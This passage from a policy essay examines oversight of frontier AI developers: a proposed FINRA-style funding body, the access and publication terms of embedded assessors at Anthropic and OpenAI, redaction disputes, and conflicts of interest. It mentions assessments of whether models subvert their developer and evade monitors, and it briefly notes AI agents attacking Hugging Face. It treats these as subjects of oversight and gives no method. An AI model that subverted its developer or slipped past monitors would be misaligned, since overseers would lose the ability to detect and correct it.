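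A separate proposal would create an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and their fees fund most of its work. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. An AI version could pay specialists more and revise technical standards faster than a government can.

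FINRA's record also shows the weaknesses of this approach. Allen Stanford's firm sold fraudulent certificates of deposit worth about $7 billion. In 2009, FINRA's own review committee found that staff had received credible warnings about the firm from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. They didn't act effectively, partly because they were unsure whether the certificates were within FINRA's jurisdiction. An AI body whose rules covered only released models could have the same doubt about an incident during testing.

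FINRA also oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers. If six companies funded a similar body in equal shares and were free to withdraw, it would risk losing a sixth of its budget whenever it was strict with one of them. Membership and fees would therefore have to be compulsory, which would probably require an act of Congress.

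The draft order for such a body stalled in August 2026, and the assessors who have started work since then did so at companies' invitation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions that the company signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI also presents its new assessments as fulfilling the accord. A pledge like this can bring assessors in quickly, but each company still negotiates its own terms with them.

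### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, both companies promised to let outside assessors work inside them with access like an employee's. What they have arranged so far differs considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad risk assessments, starting with how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models subvert their developer, and whether monitors would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
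| Length | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with restrictions on what staff say | Its own report, but no results on models used only internally |
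| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names two further assessors: METR, which will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. Goodfire's work may well be useful, but a regulator should not count it as an independent assessment.

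Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model OpenAI had never released. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority will see them, but the committee is part of the organisation under assessment.

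The other main dispute is over access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

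Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Requiring confirmation is sensible because an employee may be mistaken. But an employee who has to be introduced through the company is less likely to mention anything its managers won't admit. Apollo has the right to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If OpenAI declined often, readers would at least know there was something to ask about.

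METR had broad enough access at Anthropic to change the picture the public had been given. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, but a reader would probably have imagined a lower number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

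Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for this work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest at rating agencies, which take payment from the companies they rate, but an assessor who works by invitation still depends on the developer for future invitations.

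Anthropic does pay another assessor, the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a second reason to prefer favourable findings. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not be financially dependent on the company they evaluate. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged, when it announced the partnership, that pooled or government funding would be better. A levy on all frontier developers, with a public body assigning the assessors, would provide pooled funding and closely resemble what worked in Gujarat.

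### Secrecy and the basis of a verdict

The assessment with the broadest access so far was also the most heavily redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which four companies provided internal models, says that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from a few noted exceptions.

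A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for the missing material. White (2026), who heads its UK and Ireland operations, refused in a letter on 4 December. White wrote that the information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly about safety. If the report explained how to double the pace of AI research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was investigating. The same reason is also very convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead of its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material it really covers. METR (2026) dealt with this problem in an earlier review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 by reading the unredacted version and saying whether it agreed with the stated reasons for each kind of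 redaction. That helps, although readers still have to trust METR's opinion of what they can't see.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the best case for publishing more. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. When an accredited laboratory reports the strength of a steel beam, few people need to see its notes, because any competent laboratory would get about the same result. With AI, by contrast, METR says that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and the company's were very uncertain how to combine them. Another team might have reached a different verdict from the same documents. Secrecy therefore does the most damage where the science is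 immature.

Some details should still stay secret, such as a working method for getting a model to design a pathogen. The public loses little if an assessor reports only that such a method exists, how well it works and whether the company has blocked it. Commercial secrets deserve weaker protection. The regulator and a second team of assessors could see them at once under a duty of confidentiality, and the developer could publish them after a year or two, when competitors would gain less. A finding that merely embarrasses the company deserves no protection, and Apollo's terms with OpenAI already reflect this.

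At present the company usually decides which of these categories a passage belongs to. Transluce can appeal against a redaction, but only to OpenAI's executives and the safety committee of its foundation. A regulator or an independent arbitrator would be a better judge, because neither would lose customers if the passage were published.

A regulator that grants permission needs to see more than the public does. If it reads only the redacted report, it must rely on the assessor's word, as buyers of mortgage securities relied on a rating without seeing the loans. The law should let the regulator read everything the assessor read and question the assessor about it. The public could judge the assessor partly by the accuracy of its forecasts. Before each release, the assessor could publish a few specific ones, such as how many serious incidents the company will have in the next six months, and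 anyone could later compare them with what happened.
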